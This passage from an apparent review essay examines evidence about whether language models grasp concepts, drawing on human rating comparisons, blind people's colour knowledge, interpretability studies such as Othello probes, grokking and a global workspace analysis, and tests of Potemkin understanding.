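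Information that helps predict ratings is not necessarily knowledge of how things look or sound. Researchers have also predicted such ratings from older word vectors, with varying success, by fitting a formula that converts the vectors into scores. Fine-tuning might do something similar inside the model. The model would then be learning how people use the scale rather than anything new about the things being rated, such as harps.

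The base model's score for vision supports this explanation. Its ratings had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08), even though GPT-4o-mini accepts images and developers presumably trained it on many of them. Given how well GPT-4 did on vision, it is more plausible that the test failed to bring out what GPT-4o-mini had learned from images than that it had learned almost nothing from them about which words stand for visible things. GPT-4 also rated words in lists that began with practice examples, whereas GPT-4o-mini had to give a single number for a single word. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini gave "shouter" similar ratings for all the senses and body parts, and after fine-tuning it gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth.

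Wu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations, because the words it rated well afterwards were not the ones it had rated well before. But they calculated this from the model's answers, not its internal vectors. Someone who had misunderstood a questionnaire would also answer very differently after an explanation, without having changed any concepts.

The poor results of training on questions also suggest that much of the improvement was in skill at rating, since better knowledge of how things look should help in either format. But the comparison was uneven, because the third copy had about 800 questions to learn from, while the copy trained on English ratings had 25,938 examples. It would be more informative to test whether training on ratings helps a model answer questions about unfamiliar objects.

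### Choosing the odd one out

People can use a concept without being able to rate it, so another method uses choices instead. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a spoon, a fork and a hat, and picks the one least like the others. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes a database of 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. These objects can form more than a billion groups of three, so the database contains less than half a percent of them. Researchers use these choices to estimate a smaller set of dimensions that would predict the remaining choices.

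Ramidi and Scharp report that Du and co-workers compared people's choices with those of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They reduced each group's choices to 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as one that separated animals from other things and another that concerned fine-grained patterns. The models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones, and with activity in brain areas that respond especially to faces and places. This is good evidence that the models sort objects by many of the same criteria as people. But Du and co-workers estimated the dimensions from choices, so a model might make similar choices without representing the dimensions separately inside.

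Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked at internal vectors instead. They used Llama 3 70B before any fine-tuning, when it had learned only to predict text. Given a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", the model had to supply the word, "moon". With 24 examples of the task, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the vectors the model had formed from the descriptions to predict human judgments.

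They also tested whether the model was just repeating pairs from its prompt. When the only example paired a description with a false label, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often despite the false example. This suggests that it used relations between concepts as well as looking up descriptions.

About 91% of the time, the vectors put objects into the categories people use. They also predicted how people rank things on particular properties, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and property. They did less well on the odd-one-out task, where they predicted 52.4% of human choices. Guessing would get 33.3% right, and the researchers estimated that, because people's choices differ, no method could predict more than about 67.7%. The vectors therefore covered about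 56% of the distance from guessing to that limit. Older word vectors, which predicted 43.5% of choices, covered about 30%.

The researchers conclude that human-like concepts can emerge purely from language prediction, without real-world grounding. Their results support this for categories and for many properties of ordinary objects. The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture, as a theory based on perception would predict. The conclusion also describes how the model learned, but not where its information came from. The model learned about speed from sentences written by people who had seen animals run, so Harnad could accept every result and still deny that the model's words are grounded.

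The paper also acknowledges that models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text. Humanlike structure in a model's vectors is therefore only partial evidence that the model uses concepts as people do.

### Categories and their typical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as an orange compared with a squash as a fruit. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether embeddings reflect these differences. They digitised ratings from psychological studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with vectors from more than 40 models.

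When a program grouped the vectors by distance, its groups overlapped substantially with the human categories. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the average score was about 0.45 for the starting vectors and 0.55 for the best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million learned numbers, reached 0.60, and word2vec did about as well as much newer models. A model apparently doesn't need to be large or generally capable to recover the main human categories from text. But most models matched people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category only weakly, with correlations below 0.2.

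Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and detail. A system that groups items together needs less information to describe them, but loses whatever distinguishes them within the group. They measure the total cost of a grouping as

L = I + βD

where I measures how much detail the grouping keeps, D is the average squared distance from each item's vector to the centre of its group, and β sets how much D counts. If there are N items, and n stands for the number in each group, then

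I = log₂N − (1/N) Σ n log₂n

For eight birds in two groups of four, I is 3 − 2, or 1 bit. Giving every bird its own group raises I to 3 bits and reduces D to zero. A good grouping balances I and D to keep their total low.

Shani and colleagues found that the models' categories have a lower total than human ones. They conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them think flexibly. This is a reasonable explanation of human categories, but the comparison favours the models. The formula measures distances between vectors, and the program that formed the models' groups works by reducing those same distances. Groups that people formed for other purposes should therefore score worse, whatever those purposes were.

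The weak results for typicality may also depend on which vectors the researchers used. They calculated the main correlations from the starting vectors, which are the same in every context. Llama's vectors for whole descriptions predicted human rankings much better, although those rankings concerned properties such as speed rather than typicality. Neither study included the leading commercial models, whose internal vectors outside researchers cannot inspect.

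### What comes to mind

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract concepts. They repeated, with models, an experiment in which people list whatever comes to mind for a word. For "art", someone might think of a painting, a feeling of awe or the idea of creativity. They asked the models for four responses to each of 293 abstract nouns and sorted the responses into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words.

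The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions or internal states much less often. For each kind of response, the researchers correlated how often people gave it for each word with how often the models did. The best model's correlation with people averaged 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not do reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

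Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. The original participants responded to German words, while the models received English translations, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave similar figures, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 between people. The human figures also measure agreement between the averages of two groups. They are too high a standard for a single speaker, because an individual who listed four things for each word would match the group average much less closely. The use of group averages does not explain why so many different models differ from people in the same direction.

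The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked for ratings instead. The same 21 models rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of this information but, when responding freely, do not use it as people do.

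Two small Gemma models provided further evidence for this. Some of their features, which are internal directions that respond to a particular property, tracked the human ratings. Artificially strengthening a feature linked to social life made the model list more social properties. It did not make the model's responses humanlike overall, because a fixed push favours one kind of response whether or not a person would give it in that case.

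The authors attribute the reliance on verbal associations to training on text prediction, and doubt that more such training will close the gap. Training as an assistant may instead have taught models to treat such a request as a request for definitions. If emotions and sensations are parts of human concepts, as Barsalou's theory implies, a model that leaves them out may have a different concept of art. But if people just tend to mention them, the model may have the same concept and a different style of answering.

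Training on images might not help models much with abstract words. A 2021 study by Pezzelle and co-workers, cited by Chlapanis and colleagues, found that it brought models' representations closer to people's for pairs of concrete words but did little for abstract ones.

### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth understand colour words and know a great deal about colours without having seen them, which makes a model's difficulties with colour weaker evidence that it lacks human understanding. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can reason about the causes of an object's colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less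 strongly than sighted people do.

Blind people's knowledge of appearance also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and co-workers, who compared how blind and sighted people sort animals by appearance. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In an earlier study by Connolly and co-workers, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects.

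Llama's vectors similarly captured a lot about objects but fell short where people relied on colour. Such gaps do not show that the blind participants failed to understand "banana", so similar gaps in a model do not show that it fails to understand the word either.

Blind people might still learn about colour through their other senses, which a text-trained model does not have. John Locke described a blind man who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* uses brain imaging to assess whether blind people learn about colour this way. When people judged how similar colours are, brain activity reflected the similarities in a visual area for sighted participants and in language-related areas for blind participants. This suggests that blind people learn the relations between colours largely from language. Two people can therefore agree that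 red is closer to orange than to green while their brains represent the similarity differently.

Blind and sighted people differ less on other words for visual things. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports no especially large differences in brain activity between the two groups when they distinguished words with similar meanings, such as "flash" and "sparkle". It suggests that both groups represent such words in an abstract network that does not depend on sight.

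These results are good evidence that a person can have a visual concept without visual experience. But the participants, like Helen Keller, had other senses, so the results are weaker evidence about a system with no senses.

### How far people differ from each other

Sighted speakers also differ over ordinary concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant saw 36 pairs twice, and the two answers matched 88% of the time, so most answers were not random guesses. A program sorted participants into groups with similar answers, adding a group only if doing so improved predictions of their answers enough to justify the extra complexity.

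The researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning in the population. They also reported that people agreed only 50% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret. If 70% of people choose the penguin, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and an even split gives the lowest possible rate, 50%. Since the paper reports values as low as 33% for some concepts, it must have measured something other than simple agreement. The groups are better evidence of variation because the program accounted for how consistently individuals answered. Participants also expected others to agree with them more often than others actually did.

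People with the same concepts can give different answers about similarity. Two people who know the same facts about finches may compare a finch with a penguin differently if one considers that both are birds and the other considers where they live. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* found variation in a more basic judgment, whether something belongs to a category at all. For most of the everyday categories it examined, people fell into groups that used different but closely related criteria for membership.

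An AGI could therefore disagree with the average person and still have concepts within the human range. Most comparisons of models with people use averages across many people, so they cannot show whether a model falls within that range. Researchers could test this directly with Marti and colleagues' method by adding several models' answers to those of the human participants and checking whether the program groups the models with people or on their own.

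## What the inside of trained models shows

A model might contain humanlike vectors without using them to produce its answers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out which internal states a trained network uses and how. Their results can help show whether an AGI's success comes from general abilities or from a very large collection of shortcuts. They are also relevant to Titus's claim that a system understands only if what its states mean helps explain what it does.

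### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small program that reads one piece of information from a model's activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer registers that a text is about a bridge. They run many texts through the model, some about bridges and some not, and record the layer's activity for each text as a vector **x**. They then look for a list of weights **w** and a number b that make

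**w** · **x** + b

positive for the bridge texts and negative for the others. If **w** is (2, −1, 0.5) and b is −1, the vector (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) scores 1.3 and counts as a bridge text, while (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) scores −1.2 and does not. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the layer contains the information. The choice of examples matters, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain. A probe meant to detect politicians may detect people in general if none of the contrasting texts mention people.

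Probes find only what researchers decide to look for. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody thought of in advance. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for a large number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A single neuron therefore usually contributes to many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates each activity vector **x** into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, and then tries to rebuild **x** from the list. In a common version, training minimises

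|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where **x̂** is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the penalty for using many entries at once. The penalty keeps most entries at zero, so each remaining entry often corresponds to something recognisable. Researchers identify it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The features researchers find depend partly on their own choices. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that different settings yield coarser or finer features, and they question whether a network has a single correct set. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a study in which sparse autoencoders appeared to find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

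Even a reliable readout shows only that the information is present. After a model reads a page about bridges, its activity will contain traces of the page, and a powerful probe might compute the topic from them even if the model never does. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model whose simulated winds include jet streams that an expert could detect, though no variable in the program represents them.

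Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by strengthening it, removing it or swapping it for another, then checking whether the output changes as it should if the state represents what they think it does. This is much better evidence than a probe alone. It still doesn't settle what the state is about, since a state that controls what a model says about bridges could represent bridges themselves or only how people write about them.

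### Concepts that control what a model says

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding means connecting the different ways the same thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and tracking changes. Principled understanding means connecting many facts through a general rule.

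Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Adly Templeton and co-workers at Anthropic found in 2024 by using a sparse autoencoder on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures and in descriptions that did not name it. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, so it was not just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

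The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model answered that it was an AI and had none. The altered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and towers.

The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model says, and that the effect relates to the bridge. But the feature never reaches ten times its maximum in normal use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what it ordinarily does. A state that only made bridge-related words more likely could also produce much of this behaviour. The feature's response to pictures and to descriptions in different languages is better evidence of something like a concept, because these inputs share few or no words.

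Other features are more abstract. One for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. In a different model, a feature for eyes responded to the colon in a typed smiley face and to lines of code that draw eyes. People who think meaning lies in relations among concepts can cite such cases as evidence, since the model relates things that look nothing alike, but Harnad's objection about grounding still applies.

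### Keeping track of a board

Facts change, so a system that understands what is happening needs more than a fixed store of associations. The best-known test of whether a model can track changes uses the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can alter many squares, so a list of past moves does not directly show which discs are black.

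In 2023, Kenneth Li and co-workers trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They withheld every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorised.

The researchers next tried to read the state of each square from the model's activity. Simple linear probes, like the one above, did badly. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe might compute part of the answer itself. Neel Nanda and co-workers solved the problem by looking for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. The earlier ones had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours"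 on the next, so finding its colour requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is.

Both groups also changed discs on the model's internal board by altering the state that represented them. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model used its internal board to choose moves, and did not just predict them from common sequences.

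Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, yet the model tracked the board imperfectly. Near the end of a game, it seemed to rely less on tracking the board and more on simpler shortcuts. Success at Othello shows that prediction can produce an internal model of a situation, but not that it usually does, because language describes a world with no fixed list of objects or moves.

### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

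Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how language models represent ordinary events. They used four kinds of sentences: probable (cooling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with yesterday). The sentences in their main set were about equally rare in ordinary text, so a model could not easily tell the kinds apart by how often the sentences appeared in its training data.

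For each pair of categories, the researchers recorded the model's vector at the full stop of each sentence, subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences over many matched pairs:

**v** = average of (**r**₊ − **r**₋)

The resulting direction runs, for example, from impossible to improbable. To classify a new pair of sentences, the researchers checked which sentence's vector lay further along it. The directions also worked for kinds of impossibility they weren't learned from. For example, a direction learned from sentences about baking a cake in a freezer could be tested on sentences about a person about to be born with wings.

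The team tested eleven models with up to 13 billion learned numbers, and the directions worked reliably only in those with at least two billion. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), which describes the work, reports roughly 85% accuracy even in telling improbable events from impossible ones, which is among the hardest distinctions to make. Guessing would be right half the time.

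The internal directions usually did better than the probabilities the models gave to whole sentences, so a model may contain better information about what is possible than its word predictions suggest. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, by Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, had found that models sometimes rate a sentence describing an impossible event, such as a brake giving a car a parking ticket, as more likely than one describing an improbable event. The word "brake" is closely related to cars, which raises its probability. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that probabilities did separate the four categories in its own sentences, so the result depends on which sentences are tested.

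The directions also reflected human disagreement. Lepori and colleagues fitted a formula that used a sentence's position along three of them to predict how many people would call the event it described possible. They then tested the formula on events they hadn't used to fit it. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

| Someone is about to ... | People who said it was possible | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
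|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The middle case is the most informative, because people disagreed about it and the model's vector also placed it between the clear cases. The direction that separated impossible from nonsensical sentences matched people's ratings of how easy a sentence is to imagine. This bears on claims about perception, because the models had learned from text.

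The evidence that models use these directions is much weaker. In a preliminary test, the researchers added the directions to two models' activity while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Pushed towards the impossible, one model had someone fix a car with "a new car" or "a broken mirror". The completions became less probable overall, as expected, but many were odd rather than impossible, and pushing a model in an arbitrary direction might also produce odd sentences. The study therefore shows that these models encode something close to human judgments of possibility, but it does not yet show that they rely on it when generating text.

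### From memorised sums to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz's example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add on a circle, as people do with hours on a clock. Sums wrap around at 113 instead of 12, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums, much as Blockhead would on a conversation missing from its table. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a sudden improvement that researchers call grokking. In this experiment, grokking happened only when training also penalised large weights, which made thousands of memorised answers harder to keep.

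Nanda and co-workers worked out what the network had learned. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using rules such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

It then gave every candidate answer c a score that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The correct answer always scores 1, but so close to the top the curve is nearly flat, and neighbouring answers score almost as much. The network therefore added the scores from five circles with different values of k. A simplified version with two circles shows why this helps.

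| Candidate for 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

Each wrong answer nearly ties with the correct one on one circle but loses clearly on the other.

The researchers confirmed this by testing the network at different stages of training. They removed the parts that carried out the rule to see how well memorisation worked alone and, separately, removed everything else to see how well the rule worked alone. The rule had developed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. Accuracy jumped later, as training cleared away the memorised answers.

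This is the clearest case of a network trained on prediction replacing a lookup table with a general method. But the network could do nothing else, such as count apples, notice that a bill was wrong or explain what a sum is. If it understood anything, it understood a rule for combining 113 symbols, which is much less than a child understands by "plus".

### Good predictions from a patchwork

Large models often combine several partial methods. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one part estimated the answer at around 92, others calculated that it ended in 95 or in 5, and together they gave the correct answer. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model used one pathway that favoured sports in general and another that connected Jordan with basketball. Later work on the Othello model also found many local rules, including one that updated certain squares only if the move was to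 A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which support understanding while others are memorised fragments or shallow shortcuts. A worse mechanism may also outweigh a better one. Researchers found a part of a model that correctly followed an argument's logical form, but other parts still made the model less likely to accept valid arguments with absurd premises.

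People use shortcuts too, and judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable, so a patchwork alone doesn't show that a system lacks understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ in being able to override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things. If they are right, finding one impressive mechanism in an AGI would not show that the AGI usually relies on that mechanism to produce its answers.

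Keyon Vafa and co-workers tested whether a model that predicts well has found the underlying principle. *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an MIT article about the research, introduces the problem by comparing Johannes Kepler with Isaac Newton. Kepler could predict where planets would go, while Newton explained why, with laws that also apply to other moving objects.

Researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, since the same forces produce the orbits. But the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The model behaved as if it had learned shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for forces.

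This method can show that a model lacks the law connecting a planet's position and speed to other problems, even if a probe finds both quantities inside the model. The result is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't prove a model has learned a general principle. It is weaker evidence about whether a model grasps meaning, because Kepler understood the word "planet" without knowing Newton's laws.

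### Why a model of the world may not be enough

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that even if an AGI represented objects and how they change, this would not amount to human understanding. The paper does not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

One of their examples is a computer made of falling dominoes, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, and the rest of the arrangement tests whether 641 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. One row falls only if it does. The best explanation for why that row stays up is that 641 is prime. An observer who tracked every domino could also explain that no neighbouring domino hit the row, but no list of standing and fallen dominoes contains the fact that 641 is prime.

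They make a similar point about mathematical proofs. A student can verify every step of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without seeing why anyone would take those steps. Likewise, someone who pictures electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom has missed the point if they don't know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

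A defender could reply that a world model can include abstract facts, such as that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything a person understands can count as part of a world model, the claim that understanding requires one becomes hard to test. This is a fair objection to the term "world model", but it does not count against models that have abstract states. The network that learned to add on a circle had learned a rule, not just recorded which symbols it had seen.

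The examples also concern deeper understanding than most words require. People can know what "domino" and "prime" mean without seeing at once that the falling dominoes are testing whether a number is prime. But the Othello model's internal board still captures much less than a player knows, since the player also understands that Othello is a game and that someone is trying to win.

### A shared workspace and the question of experience

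*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, provides the most direct evidence that one internal state can serve many purposes. It draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's work happens in separate, unconscious processes, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can use.

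The researchers looked for states that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so. They changed the activity **h** at one layer slightly, measured how this would affect the model's final layer at the same and later tokens, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂**h**_final / ∂**h**_layer)

J shows which words a state tends to make the model produce in general, rather than in any one text. Applying J to the model's activity at a given moment produces a ranked list of words. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. The researchers call the states they found this way the J-space.

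In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe an experiment in which the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence. The J-space contained 9 and then 7. Their commentary is not fully independent, since Anthropic invited it, according to the company's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but the two neuroscientists developed the theory that inspired the work.

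In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-space state for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. Its answer for the word for "hello" changed from "hola" to "bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

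This comes close to what conceptual role semantics requires. A state that only made the word "French" more likely would not explain the answer about currency. The model drew several conclusions from one state, and they changed together. The best explanation includes what the state represents, so the experiment also supports the view that a language model can meet Titus's criterion, at least in some tasks. But the model's ability to write Spanish did not depend on this state. Using a language fluently and reasoning about it relied on partly separate mechanisms, so fluent text alone is poor evidence that a model is using the mechanisms for reasoning.

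When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space states, the model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. The J-space accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. It held about 25 active words at a time, though later analysis suggested these expressed only around six separate ideas. The method mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as only an approximate picture of the workspace.

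None of this settles whether the model has experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal experience. Gurnee and colleagues studied access and take no position on experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They see the study as substantial evidence that the model has one of the two properties they require of a conscious machine, and they see early signs of the other, the ability to monitor itself.

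Even people who accept their theory could doubt that the model fully meets its criteria. Signals in the brain circulate and keep the contents of the workspace active, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from first layer to last, although the text it has written feeds into later passes. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and they urge caution in comparing it with a human mind.

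The experiments show that information about Spanish reaches many processes and changes what they do. People who think experience is something more than this need another argument to conclude that the model experiences anything when it reads Spanish, because the same information could have the same effects in a system that felt nothing, if such a system is possible. The method also identifies states by their influence on words, so it could not detect an experience that the model was unable to report.

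## Tests that might separate grasp from use

Researchers can also look for a difference between grasping a word and using it well by setting tasks that a system should fail if it has only learned how people talk. A useful test word is "fragile", which means roughly "easily broken by ordinary handling". Calling a cup fragile implies that it could easily break if someone knocked it. People learn the word partly through touch, but it is also common in text, from parcel labels to reports of a fragile peace.

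### What a good test must do

A good test has to exclude memorised answers. Researchers designed Winograd schemas to require common sense. In these short puzzles, a reader has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* explains that word statistics can reveal the answer. If a model has to choose whether a roof or a tree needs repairing, it will have seen far more text about repairing roofs. "The brick hit the vase and it shattered" has the same weakness, because "vase" and "shattered" often occur together.

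The test also shouldn't fail people who plainly understand. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how well someone shows it on a given occasion. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons can also be unfair when people get instructions and practice and the models get neither.

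It is hard to design a test of grasp without assuming one theory of meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes several accounts of understanding, and the same machine can understand on one account but not on another. No single test will satisfy everyone, so it makes sense to use several and to state whom each one should persuade.

### Whether a system applies its own definition

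A system might define "fragile" correctly and then say that an eggshell is not fragile. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) study failures of this kind, which they name after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They begin by explaining that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can catch them all.

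Imagine that people only ever misunderstand "fragile" in two ways, by thinking it means "made of glass" or "valuable".

| Interpretation of "fragile" | Crystal vase | Eggshell | Gold bar | Dry leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Made of glass" | yes | no | no | no |
| "Valuable" | yes | no | yes | no |
| A machine's odd rule | yes | yes | no | no |

A question about the eggshell is then enough to test a person, because anyone who gets it right must have the correct interpretation. Let an interpretation be a function f that assigns 1 to each example x that counts as fragile and 0 to every other example, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation with f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S must be f* itself. A machine has Potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches f* on all of S but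 differs from f* elsewhere. The odd rule in the table does this, since it gets the eggshell right and the leaf wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for machines only if machines misunderstand concepts as people do. This condition is stronger than necessary, because an exam would still work if every misunderstanding, however strange, led to at least one wrong answer. But teachers know how students usually go wrong, and nobody has a comparable list for machines, so exam writers can't be sure their questions would catch a machine's misunderstandings.

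The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model defined a concept, judged whether examples fitted it, produced examples under extra constraints, and edited examples to make them fit or not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme.

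The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the generating tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The models misjudged about 28% of the examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 because the researchers doubled the rate so that 1 would represent guessing.

A model that fails in this way might have a consistent but slightly wrong concept, or no stable concept at all. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples and then judge them in a separate query. The models' judgments contradicted their earlier answers about 11% of the time overall, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

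*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. It also criticises the lack of a human baseline, without which we can't tell how much of the failure rate is peculiar to machines. Both points are fair. Its other complaint, that doubling inflates the results, is less convincing, because its corrected table also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

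Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection about definitions. In a further analysis, they required a model to judge some examples correctly as well to pass the keystone, and the rate of later success rose only modestly. But to succeed later, a model had to answer ten more questions correctly. A system that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do this in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰).

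Some of the tasks were also difficult for reasons unrelated to the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. Two of the models failed every generating task in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none on psychological bias.

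*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports a similar gap in arithmetic, where models correctly explain how to compare decimals but can't do it reliably. It likens the models to patients who can describe actions they can't perform. Such failures are hard to interpret, because a patient who can no longer tie her shoelaces may still know what tying them means.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts, again comparing what each model produced with its own later judgment of it. Most of the models were newer, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 when a model gave a single valid example and 0.60 when it listed several. So newer models still contradict themselves, though not often on the simplest task.

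The study also found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified, so consistency doesn't guarantee a correct concept. A system that called all expensive things "fragile", and always recognised its own examples, would get a perfect score for consistency. Someone who knows what "fragile" means also has to check its answers.

### Carrying the concept to new cases

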